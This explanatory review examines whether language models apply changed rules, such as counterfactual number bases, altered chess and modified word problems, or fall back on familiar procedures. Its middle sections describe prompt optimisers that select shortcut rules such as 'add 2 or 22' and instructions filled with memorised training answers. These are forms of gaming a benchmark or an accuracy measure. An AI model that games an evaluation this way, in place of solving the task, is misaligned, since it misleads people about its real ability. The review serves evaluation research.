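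GPT-4 also had to write programs in the new language. Its success rate on a benchmark of short programming problems fell by 19 points, from 87.4% to 68.2%. On the 53 problems where the standard solution would fail in the new language, the success rate fell by 42 points, from 82.5% to 40.5%. The drop over the whole benchmark was less than half as large because many of its problems have a solution that works whichever way the positions are numbered.

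In the chess task, GPT-4 always gave the correct starting squares for the swapped knights and bishops. But the swap reduced its accuracy at judging whether openings were legal from 87.8% to 53.6% with step-by-step working, and from 73.8% to 50.0% without it.

GPT-4 failed on the altered board, but it was not simply applying the rules of normal chess. Half of the 400 openings were legal only on the normal board and the other half only on the altered one, so a model that kept applying the normal rules would get nearly every question about the altered board wrong and score close to zero. A model that guessed or always gave the same answer would score about 50%.

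### From a fall in accuracy to a cause

From these falls in accuracy, Wu and colleagues inferred that GPT-4 relied at least partly on procedures that suit only the usual rules.

GPT-4 got 82.3% of the base-8 sums right on a test where every base-10 answer was wrong, which it could not have done by reciting base-10 answers. Wu and colleagues also found that models that did better on the usual version of a task mostly did better on the changed version, and that variants that were harder under one rule were also harder under the other. They concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model.

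The inference also depends on the two versions of a task being equally hard. Wu and colleagues acknowledged differences between bases, but their sampling also affected how often columns carry. Every sum they used in bases 8 and 9 has at least one carry, whereas about a quarter of all two-digit sums in base 10 have none. Carries can't explain much of the gap, though, because GPT-4 was almost perfect in base 10 with or without them.

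In *RE-IMAGINE*, Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) tried to control for difficulty more systematically. They altered school-level word problems, sometimes by adding a final statement that overrode an earlier detail, such as the number of eggs used for baking. Most models got about 95% of the original problems right but did markedly worse on those with an overriding statement. To check whether longer solutions explained the drop, they counted the arithmetic operations each problem required. Models did worse on altered problems with three operations than on original problems with seven.

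This is good evidence that length alone does not explain such gaps. But counting operations does not capture the work of going back and revising a premise, which could be hard for any solver. The experiment also changed the problems' contents but not the rules of arithmetic. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was more robust than the other models. As in Wu and colleagues' study, examples helped. Most models did significantly better on the altered problems when the prompt included solved examples of both the original and altered problems.

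Wu and colleagues accepted that exposure to other bases in training might instead have led them to underestimate the gap. The problem has probably grown, because they published their data and the models' responses, and later models may have trained on them. Other researchers have also used the same bases. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), for example, includes tests of arithmetic in bases 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16.

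People, too, might do worse in base 9, at least at first. Wu and colleagues suggested that people have the competence to adapt to a new rule, even if they need time to show it, but they did not test any people. The same distinction between competence and performance could apply to GPT-4 in base 8, where one worked example was enough for it to show an ability it had not shown on the first test.

Even in a fair comparison, a large gap would not show what a model was doing instead of base-9 addition. Always adding 11 to the ordinary sum, the base-9 counterpart of "always add 22", would score about 39% on a random sample of such problems, close to GPT-4's 38.6% with step-by-step working. The match is no evidence that GPT-4 used that shortcut, because frequent slips could produce the same score. The wrong answers would be more informative. Wu and colleagues released the models' responses, so anyone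 can check how many of the wrong answers are base-10 sums.

*Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) describes a prompt that asked a model to add 411 and 421200 in base 5 and included solved examples. The right answer is 422111, but the model gave 422211. Ordinary base-10 addition gives 421611, so the model had not ignored the base. Only the third column from the right needs a carry, since 4+2 makes one five with 1 left over. The model carried correctly but wrote 2 instead of 1 in that column. A one-off slip seems most likely, although a single sum cannot rule out a consistent mistake.

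### Reasoning models and changed rules in 2025 and 2026

Results for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, say little about how well a model could answer immediately.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, tested eight reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill, Qwen3-Thinking and GPT-OSS families on addition and multiplication in base 7 and base 10. For each base and operation, the test had 50 problems at every length from one to ten digits, and each model made 32 separate attempts at every problem. Models with similar accuracy on the first attempt could differ widely in how many problems they solved at least once.

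Repeated attempts are useful because they can help to separate slips from wrong rules. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts is right is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

Two models can have the same first-attempt accuracy, the usual measure, but fail for different reasons. One might apply the right rule but make so many errors that it solves any given base-7 sum only one time in ten. Another might consistently apply a wrong rule that happens to give the right answer for one sum in ten. Both score 10% on the first attempt. Over 32 attempts, the first model has a 97% chance of solving each sum at least once, while the second still solves only 10% of the sums.

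Real models are harder to classify. A mixture of easy and hard problems can also produce a low ceiling, since even a model with the right rule might fail at ten-digit multiplication. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* found that continued fine-tuning could raise a model's accuracy on the first attempt while making it less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts. This happened when the training solutions involved choices between approaches but didn't show how to make them, and the models became overconfident in one approach. A model that repeats the same mistake 32 times may therefore have settled on one method while still being able to use another.

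Liu and colleagues tested open models with 1.5 billion to 120 billion weights, so their results do not establish how well the strongest commercial models would do in base 7. GPT-4's scores from 2023 are no guide to this either.

A different study reports large falls on changed mathematical rules. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, took two versions of the open model Qwen2.5 and trained them on competition mathematics by reinforcement learning, which in this case rewarded correct final answers. They then tested the models on ordinary problems and on problems with a false rule written into them:

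| Model | Ordinary problems | Problems with a false rule |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 64.2% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 74.8% | 41.2% |

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the altered problems. It identified the main rule behind each original problem, made up a new rule that contradicted it, rewrote the problem to state the new rule, and produced a new solution. Three doctoral students reviewed 50 of the altered problems and judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable. Faulty problems at that rate could explain a drop in performance of a few points, but not a drop of 28 or 34 points.

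Chen and colleagues described three of the failures in detail. In the first, the model had to do addition and subtraction before multiplication and division to find the value of (3*x* − 2)/(*x* − 2) when *x* is 0. Under this rule, the numerator is 3 × (0 − 2) = −6 and the answer is 3, but the model followed the usual order and got 1. The second problem gave a false formula for counting the divisors of a number, which yields 5 for 12. The model used the standard formula and answered 6. The third defined average speed as time divided by distance. For a journey of 120 km in two hours, the model answered 60 km/h instead of 1/60.

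In these examples, the model does seem to fall back on the usual rule. But a base-8 sum has a true answer that anyone can verify, while the divisor problem gives the model a false formula. A model that answers that 12 has 6 divisors disobeys the prompt but is correct. The expected answer to the speed problem is also dubious, because Chen and colleagues gave it in km/h, although dividing time by distance gives hours per kilometre. Some of the measured failure may therefore come from a reluctance to accept false premises rather than an inability to apply a new rule.

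The larger model answered 41.2% of the altered problems correctly, and an answer counted as correct only if it used the false rule. That score makes it hard to accept Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the failures are definitive evidence that the models recite what they know and do not reason flexibly. The three examples show that the larger model sometimes ignored a stated rule, but not how many of its other errors had the same cause. The results also do not show that reinforcement learning caused the failures, because Chen and colleagues report no scores on the altered problems from before that training.

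More recent models still have trouble with changed information, at least when a question takes several steps. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) tested models on databases in which some facts contradicted what the models would have learned in training. GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well with the original and altered databases when it only had to look up one entry. With the altered data, its accuracy was 10 points lower on questions that required it to combine tables or reason further, and 19 points lower on the hardest level. For Qwen3.5-9B, the gap rose from under 2 points on simple look-ups to 20 on the middle level.

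Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none of the improvements eliminated the gap. A small gap can be misleading for a weak model, because a model that does badly on the original data has little accuracy to lose. The experiment changed facts rather than rules, so it is only indirect evidence about arithmetic. Still, the pattern resembles GPT-4's results in base 9, where it usually gave the next number correctly but got most of the sums wrong.

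## Shortcut instructions written by a model: add 2, or add 22

A fall in accuracy does not reveal which rule a model followed instead of the intended one, but in one case from 2023, GPT-4 wrote its wrong rule down. It had to work out an instruction from solved base-8 sums without being told the base. It answered that one should add the numbers as usual and then add 2 or 22, depending on their size.

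Ye and colleagues reported this in *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer*, which introduced PE2, a method of prompt optimisation. In prompt optimisation, one model automatically searches for a better instruction to give to another. PE2 gives the model that writes the instructions more detailed guidance than earlier methods did, and it worked well on ordinary tasks. On a set of school-level word problems, a model given PE2's instruction reached 92.3% accuracy, compared with 86.0% with "Let's think step by step". The researchers found the shortcut when they tried PE2 on counterfactual tasks.

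### How PE2 searches for an instruction

GPT-4 wrote the instructions, and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, followed them. For each task, Ye and colleagues drew 100 training examples, 20 development examples for choosing between instructions, and 100 test examples. They ran each experiment five times with different random draws. The sums came from Wu and colleagues, who had left out those that can be solved correctly with ordinary addition.

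When GPT-4 had to infer the rule, the search went as follows:

1. GPT-4 read solved sums from the training set and guessed the instruction behind them. It produced 30 guesses.
2. text-davinci-003 tried each instruction on the 20 development examples, and the four most accurate went forward.
3. For each of the four, GPT-4 read sums that text-davinci-003 had got wrong, normally two at a time, with the wrong and right answers. It answered a list of questions about each sum, such as whether the instruction described the task correctly, and then rewrote the instruction. It did this four times per instruction, with a fresh batch of errors each time.
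4. The new instructions joined the old ones, and steps 2 and 3 ran again, for three rounds of rewriting in all.
5. The instruction with the highest development accuracy went on to the 100 test examples.

text-davinci-003 never saw the solved training sums, so the instruction was its only source of information about the rule.

### The rules GPT-4 wrote

One base-8 search started from an instruction to add the two numbers, which scored 0% on the development examples. By the third round, GPT-4 had written an instruction to add 2 to the sum if both numbers were below 50, and 22 if either was 50 or more. This scored 35% (7 out of 20). In base 9, GPT-4 went from plain addition to "add 11 to the result", and development accuracy rose from 0% to 20%.

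All three constants correctly adjust for carrying. In base 8, 2 corrects for a carry from the ones column and 22 for carries from both columns, for which the correction in base 9 is 11. GPT-4 apparently derived the constants from the differences between the answers and the ordinary sums, without connecting those differences to carrying. Its cut-off of 50 roughly predicts whether the second column carries, since it usually does when one of the numbers is that large. But the rule never adds 20, the correction needed when only the second column carries.

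The final instructions from one of the five runs were cruder. For base 8, PE2's instruction was to add 22 every time, and the instruction from APO, an earlier optimiser that Ye and colleagues ran for comparison, was to add 20 every time. PE2's worked example, 17+65=104, is correct in base 8. APO's examples, 22+47=89 and 74+26=120, are both wrong. The correct answers are 71 and 122, and 89 is not even a base-8 number. PE2's final instruction for base 9, to add 10, also came with a wrong example, which gives 25+18 as 53 instead of 44. GPT-4 cannot have copied the wrong answers from the training data. It seems to have calculated them from its own rule, so the examples did not test whether the rule was right.

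### How often "add 2 or 22" can be right

A model that followed the rule perfectly would correctly answer 1,232 of the 2,380 two-digit base-8 sums that involve a carry, or 51.8%. This ceiling is an original calculation that weights every sum equally, not a published result.

| Columns that carry | Correction needed | Sums | Sums the rule gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units only | 2 | 420 | 364 |
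| Second only | 20 | 1,008 | 0 |
| Both | 22 | 952 | 868 |
| Total | | 2,380 | 1,232 |

The total is the sum of two cases. If both numbers are below 50, there are 16 possible pairs of first digits, and 13 of them add up to less than eight even with a carry. Each of those 13 can go with any of the 28 pairs of last digits that produce a carry, so adding 2 is right for 13×28 = 364 sums. If either number is 50 or more, 31 of the 33 pairs of first digits add up to eight or more with a carry, so adding 22 is right for 31×28 = 868 sums.

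Most of the failures are the 1,008 sums with no carry from the units. For example, 71+22 is 113 in base 8, but the rule gives 115. When the units carry, the rule is right 90% of the time, and its 140 errors come from the cut-off. In 84 of them, both numbers are below 50 but the second column still overflows. For example, 45+36 is 103, but the rule gives 83. In the other 56, one number is in the fifties and the other in the tens, as in 54+16, which is 72, but the rule gives 92.

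Ye and colleagues illustrated the rule with 75+7=104 and 5+6=13, which suggests that their data may have included one-digit numbers. Counting those would raise the ceiling only from 51.8% to 55%. The development score of 7 out of 20 (35%) is below both figures, but a rule that is right 51.8% of the time would score that low by chance about one time in ten, so the score is weak evidence that text-davinci-003 made mistakes following the rule.

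### A shortcut that beat the correct instruction

Ye and colleagues found it concerning that models did better with these shortcuts than with an instruction to add in base 8. Over five runs, PE2's instructions averaged 37.8% accuracy on the test sums when GPT-4 had to infer the rule (37% in the paper's text). When the starting instruction named base 8, accuracy was 16.8% before optimisation and 28.2% after.

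The paper gives two conflicting versions of that starting instruction. The version in a caption is "Let's think step by step", which does not mention a base. The version in the appendix says to assume base 8 and lists the digits 0 to 7. The appendix must be right, because a model that had not been told the base should have scored close to zero on these sums. The paper's discussion also describes the models as explicitly prompted to add in base 8.

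The table gives average test accuracy in all four unusual bases. APE, the simplest method in the comparison, guesses instructions from examples and keeps the best one without rewriting it.

| Base | Base stated, before optimisation | Base stated, after PE2 | Base not stated, APE | Base not stated, APO | Base not stated, PE2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16.8% | 28.2% | 19.0% | 38.8% | 37.8% |
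| 9 | 2.6% | 9.8% | 11.2% | 23.8% | 29.4% |
| 11 | 4.8% | 5.2% | 2.4% | 5.0% | 10.4% |
| 16 | 25.6% | 52.2% | 34.4% | 55.4% | 58.0% |

PE2 beat APO on 11 of the 12 counterfactual tasks when GPT-4 had to infer the rule. On base 8, APO scored one point higher, a difference well within the variation between runs. Both methods' base-8 averages are just below the scores that a constant rule would get if applied perfectly, which are 40.0% for "always add 22" and 42.4% for "always add 20". text-davinci-003 seems to have made few errors in applying such rules, but the paper prints the final instructions from only one run, so those from the other runs may have been different.

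GPT-4 recognised base 16 (hexadecimal) from its letters and wrote an instruction to add in it, which is the real rule. Base 11 also has a letter, A for ten, and GPT-4 mistook it for hexadecimal. PE2's final instruction for base 11 includes the example A4+61=105, which is correct in base 16, but the base-11 answer is 155. The two bases give the same answer only when no column total reaches eleven.

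The shortcut scored higher in base 8 largely because text-davinci-003 was bad at base-8 addition. "Add 2 or 22" would be a poor instruction for a model that usually gets base-8 sums right when told the base, because following it perfectly could not give a score much above 50%. Asking text-davinci-003 to write out its working might have narrowed the gap, but the base-8 instructions printed in the appendix did not do this.

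### Why selecting for accuracy favours a shortcut

An instruction's expected score is roughly the share of sums its rule gets right, multiplied by the chance that the task model applies the rule correctly. "Always add 22" gives the right answer for 40% of the sums, and a model that can add in base 10 will rarely make a mistake in applying it. Base-8 addition is right for all of them, but text-davinci-003 did it correctly only 17% to 28% of the time. A search that keeps the most accurate instruction will therefore select the shortcut. A larger development set would not change that, because the shortcut does produce more right answers.

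The small development set causes a different problem. With 20 examples, an accuracy of about 40% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the search can hardly distinguish "always add 20" from "always add 22", or either from "add 2 or 22". The search also compares up to 78 instructions (30 guesses and 48 rewrites), so the highest scorer will often have been lucky. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports an example from another task where two prompts tied at 16 out of 24 development examples but differed by more than eight points on 120 new ones. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) used a search modelled on PE2 with 50 to 150 validation examples, which would cut the standard error to between four and seven points.

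GPT-4 also saw very little evidence at a time. Two randomly chosen sums with a carry need the same correction 37% of the time, and adding a single constant then fixes both. GPT-4's task in PE2 was to edit the prompt so that it "will not fail on these examples anymore", and adding a constant or an exception is enough to do that. If the current instruction is to add 22, for example, the failures will all be sums that need 2 or 20. If the batch contains two small sums that need 2, the obvious repair is an exception for small numbers. "Add 2 or 22" may have arisen this way, although Ye and colleagues show only the first and last versions of the instruction.

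Replacing "always add 22" with "add 2 or 22" corrects 364 of the 2,380 sums but breaks 84 that were right before. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) tracked which answers were fixed and broken when GPT-5 rewrote instructions for smaller models. On a legal classification test with 49 questions, the number of correct answers changed by only one, but between 13 and 17 answers switched between right and wrong. Showing GPT-5 which answers its last edit had fixed or broken reduced the switching on the examples used for feedback, but did not improve test accuracy.

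### Disputed answers and "base 80"

GPT-4 sometimes rejected the example answers instead of fitting a rule to them. In one base-9 case, it judged the instruction right and the answer wrong, and concluded that no edit was needed, even though PE2's guidance stated that the answers supplied with the examples were absolutely correct. Its bias towards base 10 was strong enough to override both the examples and the guidance.

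Ye and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a hint that the calculation might use a different base. Given base-8 sums, GPT-4 suggested base 80. It reasoned that adding 20 in base 80 was equivalent to adding 1 in base 10, and told the task model to add the numbers in base 80 and then add 1. The reasoning makes no sense, but 20 is a real base-8 correction. GPT-4 seems to have found the right difference between the answers and the ordinary sums, then invented a base to explain it.

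PE2 sometimes introduced errors even when the original instruction included the rule. In the chess task, the original instruction correctly stated that the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares. In one run, PE2's final version added the false claim that they had also swapped how they move.

### Shortcuts and overfitting in newer optimisers

The PE2 study shows that an optimiser can write a shortcut in plain words, and that the shortcut can outperform a correct instruction. It does not show how common this is, because it reports only a few selected instructions and the final ones from a single run. It also does not show what GPT-4 would do if it had to add the numbers itself, because GPT-4 was writing instructions for another model. Both models are long out of date. Research with newer models has found related behaviour on other tasks.

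Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the closest parallel in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. In one task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to work out which characters in logic puzzles were telling the truth, and for some characters the right answer was "unknown". An especially successful instruction included the false claim that the puzzles always have definite answers. This raised accuracy because Claude was usually wrong when it answered "unknown". When the researchers tested the instruction's eight parts separately, this part made a clear difference.

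The false claim came from a second model, acting as a critic, which had marked a puzzle wrongly. Feedback based on the true answers usually led to more accurate advice, such as trying several approaches before settling on "unknown". But Claude often followed that advice only partly, gave up early and scored lower. As in base 8, the model scored higher with a false instruction it could follow than with a true one it couldn't.

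Melcer and colleagues also found evidence against a general tendency to overfit. Ten passes through 30 training questions produced no sign of overfitting, and giving the optimiser deliberately wrong answers did not significantly reduce accuracy. They think that optimisation mostly improves formatting and general advice and rarely draws on individual questions. That cannot be true of base-8 sums when the base is not stated, because the answers are then the only source of information about the rule.

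Other studies do find that gains shrink on new questions. In Mitra and Mahmud's experiments, the rewritten instructions raised scores by an average of 7.9 points on validation questions and 5.2 on test questions. Three of the 12 runs that improved on validation questions got worse on test questions.

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) looked into the cause of such a gap. They had GPT-5.5 rewrite the instructions of a research agent that ran on GPT-5.4 and wrote reports with citations. Nearly half of the winning version was a list of training questions with their answers. The agent's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.202 on the 24 validation tasks but by only 0.079 on 500 tasks about other topics.

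GPT-5.5's list was an attempted shortcut, but it turned out to be useless. Even on the questions the list answered, the new instructions gained only 0.090. Lumer and colleagues concluded that the gap came from choosing between instructions on a few tasks with noisy grading, rather than from memorisation. The real improvement came largely from general rules, such as attaching one claim to each citation.

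They also found that the kind of feedback mattered. When GPT-5.5 received separate comments on each aspect of citation quality, the gain on new topics was 0.075. With a single overall score, it was −0.021. Each figure is an average of only two runs. For base-8 sums, the equivalent would be to give the optimiser a separate score for each carry case.

Some researchers are more confident that optimisers find real strategies. *GEPA* (2025), which introduced the optimiser that Lumer's team used, reports that its instructions can generalise better than examples placed in the prompt. *P^2O* (2026) argues that an instruction that only encodes training answers will not help on development questions, so selection discards it, and any instruction that survives must be a transferable strategy. This is a good argument against memorised answers, but it does not rule out "always add 22", which is not base-8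 addition yet gives the right answer for about 40% of sums, both old and new.

Keeping instructions short and general would not prevent the "always add 22" shortcut either. In *TextReg*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) attribute overfitting to instructions that grow long and fill up with narrow rules, such as a reminder to count tomatoes as vegetables. Their method discourages both, and it improved accuracy on altered or harder tasks by up to 11.8 points over an earlier optimiser. *SAGE* (2026) also links uncontrolled growth to overfitting, and reports one instruction that reached about 12,000 tokens (word fragments) as it accumulated rules. Some newer optimisers correct the problem themselves, including one in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) that removed additions it had identified as causes of overfitting. But "always add 22" is very short and applies to every sum, so a penalty on length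 and narrowness would favour it over a careful explanation of carrying.

A better safeguard is to change the test. In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish shortcuts that work only on particular tasks from those that exploit a pattern running through a whole benchmark. New tasks from the same benchmark expose only the first kind, because they still contain the pattern that the second kind exploits. The researchers therefore had one AI agent improve a system's instructions and tools while another looked for ways of presenting the same benchmark tasks that would wipe out the improvement.

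They tried this on a synthetic benchmark with known shortcuts built in. A rival optimiser raised accuracy by 11.7 points on the original version and by 3.0 points with the shortcuts removed, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Their own method raised it by 5.3 points on the original version and 23.1 with the shortcuts removed. On 21 real programming tasks, changes of format cut the rival's gain from 8.6 points to 3.8, and their own from 11.4 to 10.5. These last figures are uncertain because there were so few tasks.

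In base 8, the same idea would mean keeping the rule and changing the mix of carries. For instance, a test could use only sums with two-digit answers, where "always add 22" is never right.

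## Asking for the rule and testing it on new inputs

If a model writes its rule as a program, a computer can run the program exactly as written on new inputs, so any wrong answer must come from the rule. But in the PE2 experiments, one model wrote the instructions and another followed them, so a low score could mean either that the instructions were bad or that the second model failed to follow them correctly.

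Two methods from 2023 also ask the model for rules. In *Hypothesis Search*, a model proposes rules in words, turns them into programs and uses the programs to make predictions. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, the model proposes several rules, selects one and refines it. This second method got its good results by pairing the model with an interpreter that applied the rules.

### SolverLearner in five number bases

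Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Inductive or Deductive?*, applied the idea to changed number bases with a method called SolverLearner. The model is given eight solved sums, such as 76+76=174, and told that the base is unknown. It must identify the base and write a Python function that takes two numbers as strings and returns their sum. A Python interpreter then runs the function on the test sums.

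For comparison, the researchers asked the same models for answers directly. In each prompt, they stated the base, gave eight examples, or did both. They did not ask for step-by-step working, but they did not forbid it either.

| Model | What the model received and produced | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Base stated, answers | 60.0% | 69.7% | 99.9% | 55.1% | 81.9% |
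| GPT-4 | Base stated and examples, answers | 57.6% | 71.7% | 86.0% | 54.0% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4 | Examples only, answers | 25.5% | 26.8% | 54.5% | 26.4% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4 | Examples only, program | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | Base stated, answers | 33.0% | 11.7% | 100% | 6.6% | 29.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | Base stated and examples, answers | 37.6% | 8.9% | 100% | 8.9% | 84.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | Examples only, answers | 12.0% | 2.7% | 90.5% | 5.7% | 58.7% |
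| GPT-3.5 | Examples only, program | 57.1% | 46.2% | 100% | 9.5% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Base stated, answers | 71.0% | 18.5% | 99.6% | 33.4% | 86.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Base stated and examples, answers | 78.3% | 38.5% | 99.5% | 47.3% | 91.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Examples only, answers | 26.9% | 8.3% | 65.9% | 10.5% | 75.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Examples only, program | 0% | 0% | 100% | 9.5% | 100% |

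Cheng and colleagues concluded that these models are better at finding rules than at applying them. As further evidence, they gave GPT-3.5 correct code and asked it to work out what the code would return. It was right on 39.8% of the base-8 sums and 19.6% of the base-9 sums. The Python interpreter scored 100% on both.

Slips can't explain why the programs failed. Outside base 10, a program that added as usual would score zero on Wu and colleagues' sums, as Claude 3 did in bases 8 and 9. A program that read the numbers in base 8 but printed the total in decimal would also score zero.

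In base 11, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 both scored 9.5%. A program written for hexadecimal would be right on 9.8% of the two-digit base-11 sums whose answer differs from the base-10 one, a figure calculated for this report. Both models probably mistook base 11 for hexadecimal, as GPT-4 did in the PE2 study.

### Whether finding or applying the rule is harder

GPT-4's perfect programs are strong evidence that it could find the base when asked for a program, but weaker evidence that its trouble with direct answers came from applying the rule.

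GPT-4 got 99.9% of base-10 sums right when the prompt stated the base, but only 54.5% when it had to work from examples. Since it could add in base 10, most of that loss must come from failing to settle on base 10, perhaps because the words "the base of which is unknown" suggest something unusual. The base-8 results also suggest that GPT-4 often failed to identify the base. It got 60.0% right when told the base and 25.5% from examples, but the two scores would have been the same if it had always identified the base and then added just as accurately.

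Another way to compare the two difficulties is to keep the eight examples and either state or omit the base. In base 9, GPT-4 lost 28 points with the base stated and another 45 without it. In base 8, it lost 42 points and then another 32, so neither difficulty is consistently larger. Claude 3's base-8 results contradict the general conclusion, since it got 71.0% of the sums right when told the base but wrote a program that got none right.

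The scores for programs may also be based on very few observations. On a task about locating objects in a room, GPT-3.5's programs scored either 0% or 100% under every set of compass directions, which suggests that each score came from a single program. GPT-4's 100% in five bases could then mean that it wrote five correct programs. A direct-answer score, by contrast, averages over many sums that the model solves separately, and it can make a mistake on any of them.

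The room task's instructions may also have been unclear. With the usual compass directions, GPT-4 placed all the objects correctly in 11.9% of rooms without examples and in 100% with eight examples. It presumably knew which way north was, so the examples must have clarified something else, such as where in the room an object "to the north" should go. Cheng and colleagues counted the 11.9% as a measure of how well GPT-4 applies a stated rule, but it may mostly measure how unclear the instructions were.

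In *MatheMagic*, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) concluded the opposite, that models apply rules better than they infer them. They took equations from school-level word problems and changed the arithmetic in nine ways, such as making "+" mean multiplication or adding a constant to every result. GPT-5 scored 87.2% when given 512 examples and 96.4% when also given the rule. GPT-4o-mini scored 47.2% and 76.9%, respectively.

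These results do not directly contradict those from SolverLearner. In MatheMagic, a model that works from examples has to both find the rule and apply it, which should be harder than applying a stated rule. The sizes of the gaps are more useful than their direction. GPT-5 lost about 9 points from having to find the rule and under 4 from errors when the rule was stated. GPT-4o-mini lost 30 and 23 points, respectively.

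MatheMagic includes number bases among its nine changes but is less informative about them. It keeps the numbers in base 10 and converts only the result, so 123+10 becomes 205, which is 133 written in base 8. The stated rule was only that the numeral system had changed to base 8. A model that took this to mean ordinary base-8 addition would answer 133, which is marked wrong and is also the base-10 answer. Many questions also can't show whether a model applied the changed rule, because the usual answer was still right about 20% of the time across all nine changes.

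Other studies suggest that GPT-4 succeeded with SolverLearner partly because the task was narrow. *MIR-Bench* (2025) applied SolverLearner to a wider set of functions and found that it helped some models but did not reliably beat direct answering. Increasing the number of examples from 16 to 1,024 also improved SolverLearner's results much less than those of direct answering. *InductionBench* (2025), which draws its functions from classes of known complexity, reports that models fail even in the simplest class.

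### What the SolverLearner prompt gave away

Telling a model that the base is unknown also reveals that the rule is addition in some base, so the model only has to find the base. Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that the arithmetic task would otherwise become "overwhelmingly complex", because any rule that fitted the examples would be a candidate. GPT-4 did not have this hint when it wrote "add 2 or 22".

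The model was also given eight sums together, which helped. In base 8, each sum needs a correction of 2, 20 or 22. If the eight were drawn at random from all such sums, they would include all three corrections about 76% of the time, and the same correction would work for all eight only 0.2% of the time. In PE2, GPT-4 normally got only two examples at a time when it revised an instruction.

Writing code may also make the right rule easier to guess. Python's built-in `int` function reads a string of digits in any base from 2 to 36, so `int("76", 8)` converts 76 from base 8 in one step. The prompt specified that the inputs would be strings, which is the form `int` needs. "Convert, add and convert back" is therefore a short, familiar program, and a programmer is more likely to think of it than of adding 2 or 22.

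Python also has ready-made functions for writing numbers in bases 8 and 16, but not in base 9 or 11. This may explain why GPT-3.5's programs were perfect in base 16 and poor in base 11, although their 57.1% in base 8 fits less well. We can't tell from this experiment how much the code helped, because every request for a program also mentioned the unknown base. A cleaner experiment would vary the two separately, by asking some models for a program without mentioning bases and others for a rule in words, which a programmer would then code.

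The test sums could expose the shortcuts described earlier. In base 8, "always add 22" and "add 2 or 22" would get at most about half of them right, and even a program that made the right correction for each column but ignored incoming carries would score only about 93%. GPT-4's score of 100% rules out all of these. The main omission is sums with no carry, such as 60+16. A program that converts between bases will handle those correctly, but one built from a list of corrections might get them wrong, and this test would not detect the errors.

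### Grading the rule as well as the answer

A model can also state its rule in words. This lets it use any concept, but someone then has to judge the stated rule. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models for such rules on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must apply the same transformation to a new grid. The models received the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour, and returned both a rule and a finished grid.

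The researchers sorted the rules into three classes. "Correct-intended" rules capture the idea the puzzle's designers intended. "Correct-unintended" rules, which include shortcuts, fit all the examples in some other way. "Incorrect" rules do not fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the arbitrary number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong output for the test grid.

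The models in the table could use Python. The percentages for people leave out the roughly one in five rules that the researchers could not classify.

| Solver | Right test grids | Intended rule, among right grids | Unintended rule, among right grids | Incorrect rule, among right grids | Unintended rule, among wrong grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 52.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 20.8% |
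| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 25.3% |
| People | 73% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% | not collected |

OpenAI's o3 slightly outscored people on the grids, but it gave an unintended or incorrect rule with over a quarter of its right answers. The percentages imply that o3 gave unintended rules for about 137 puzzles and still got the test grid right in 76 of them, so checking a single test grid would miss more than half of its unintended rules.

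The comparison with people is not quite fair, because they saw pictures, without colour numbers that could mislead them. Beger and colleagues noted that nobody had tested people on the text version. Classifying the rules also took judgement. When four annotators independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed 84.8% of the time on average.

These results also bear on the dispute over whether finding or applying rules is harder, since the answer depends on how researchers present the task, even for the same model and puzzles. With text, only 9.4% of o3's wrong grids came with the intended rule, so it seldom found the rule and then failed to apply it. With images, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%, partly because it misread grid sizes and positions.

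Testing each rule on more inputs makes a shortcut less likely to get every answer right. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote programs that generate new puzzles of this kind, with ten test grids for each rule. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.2%.

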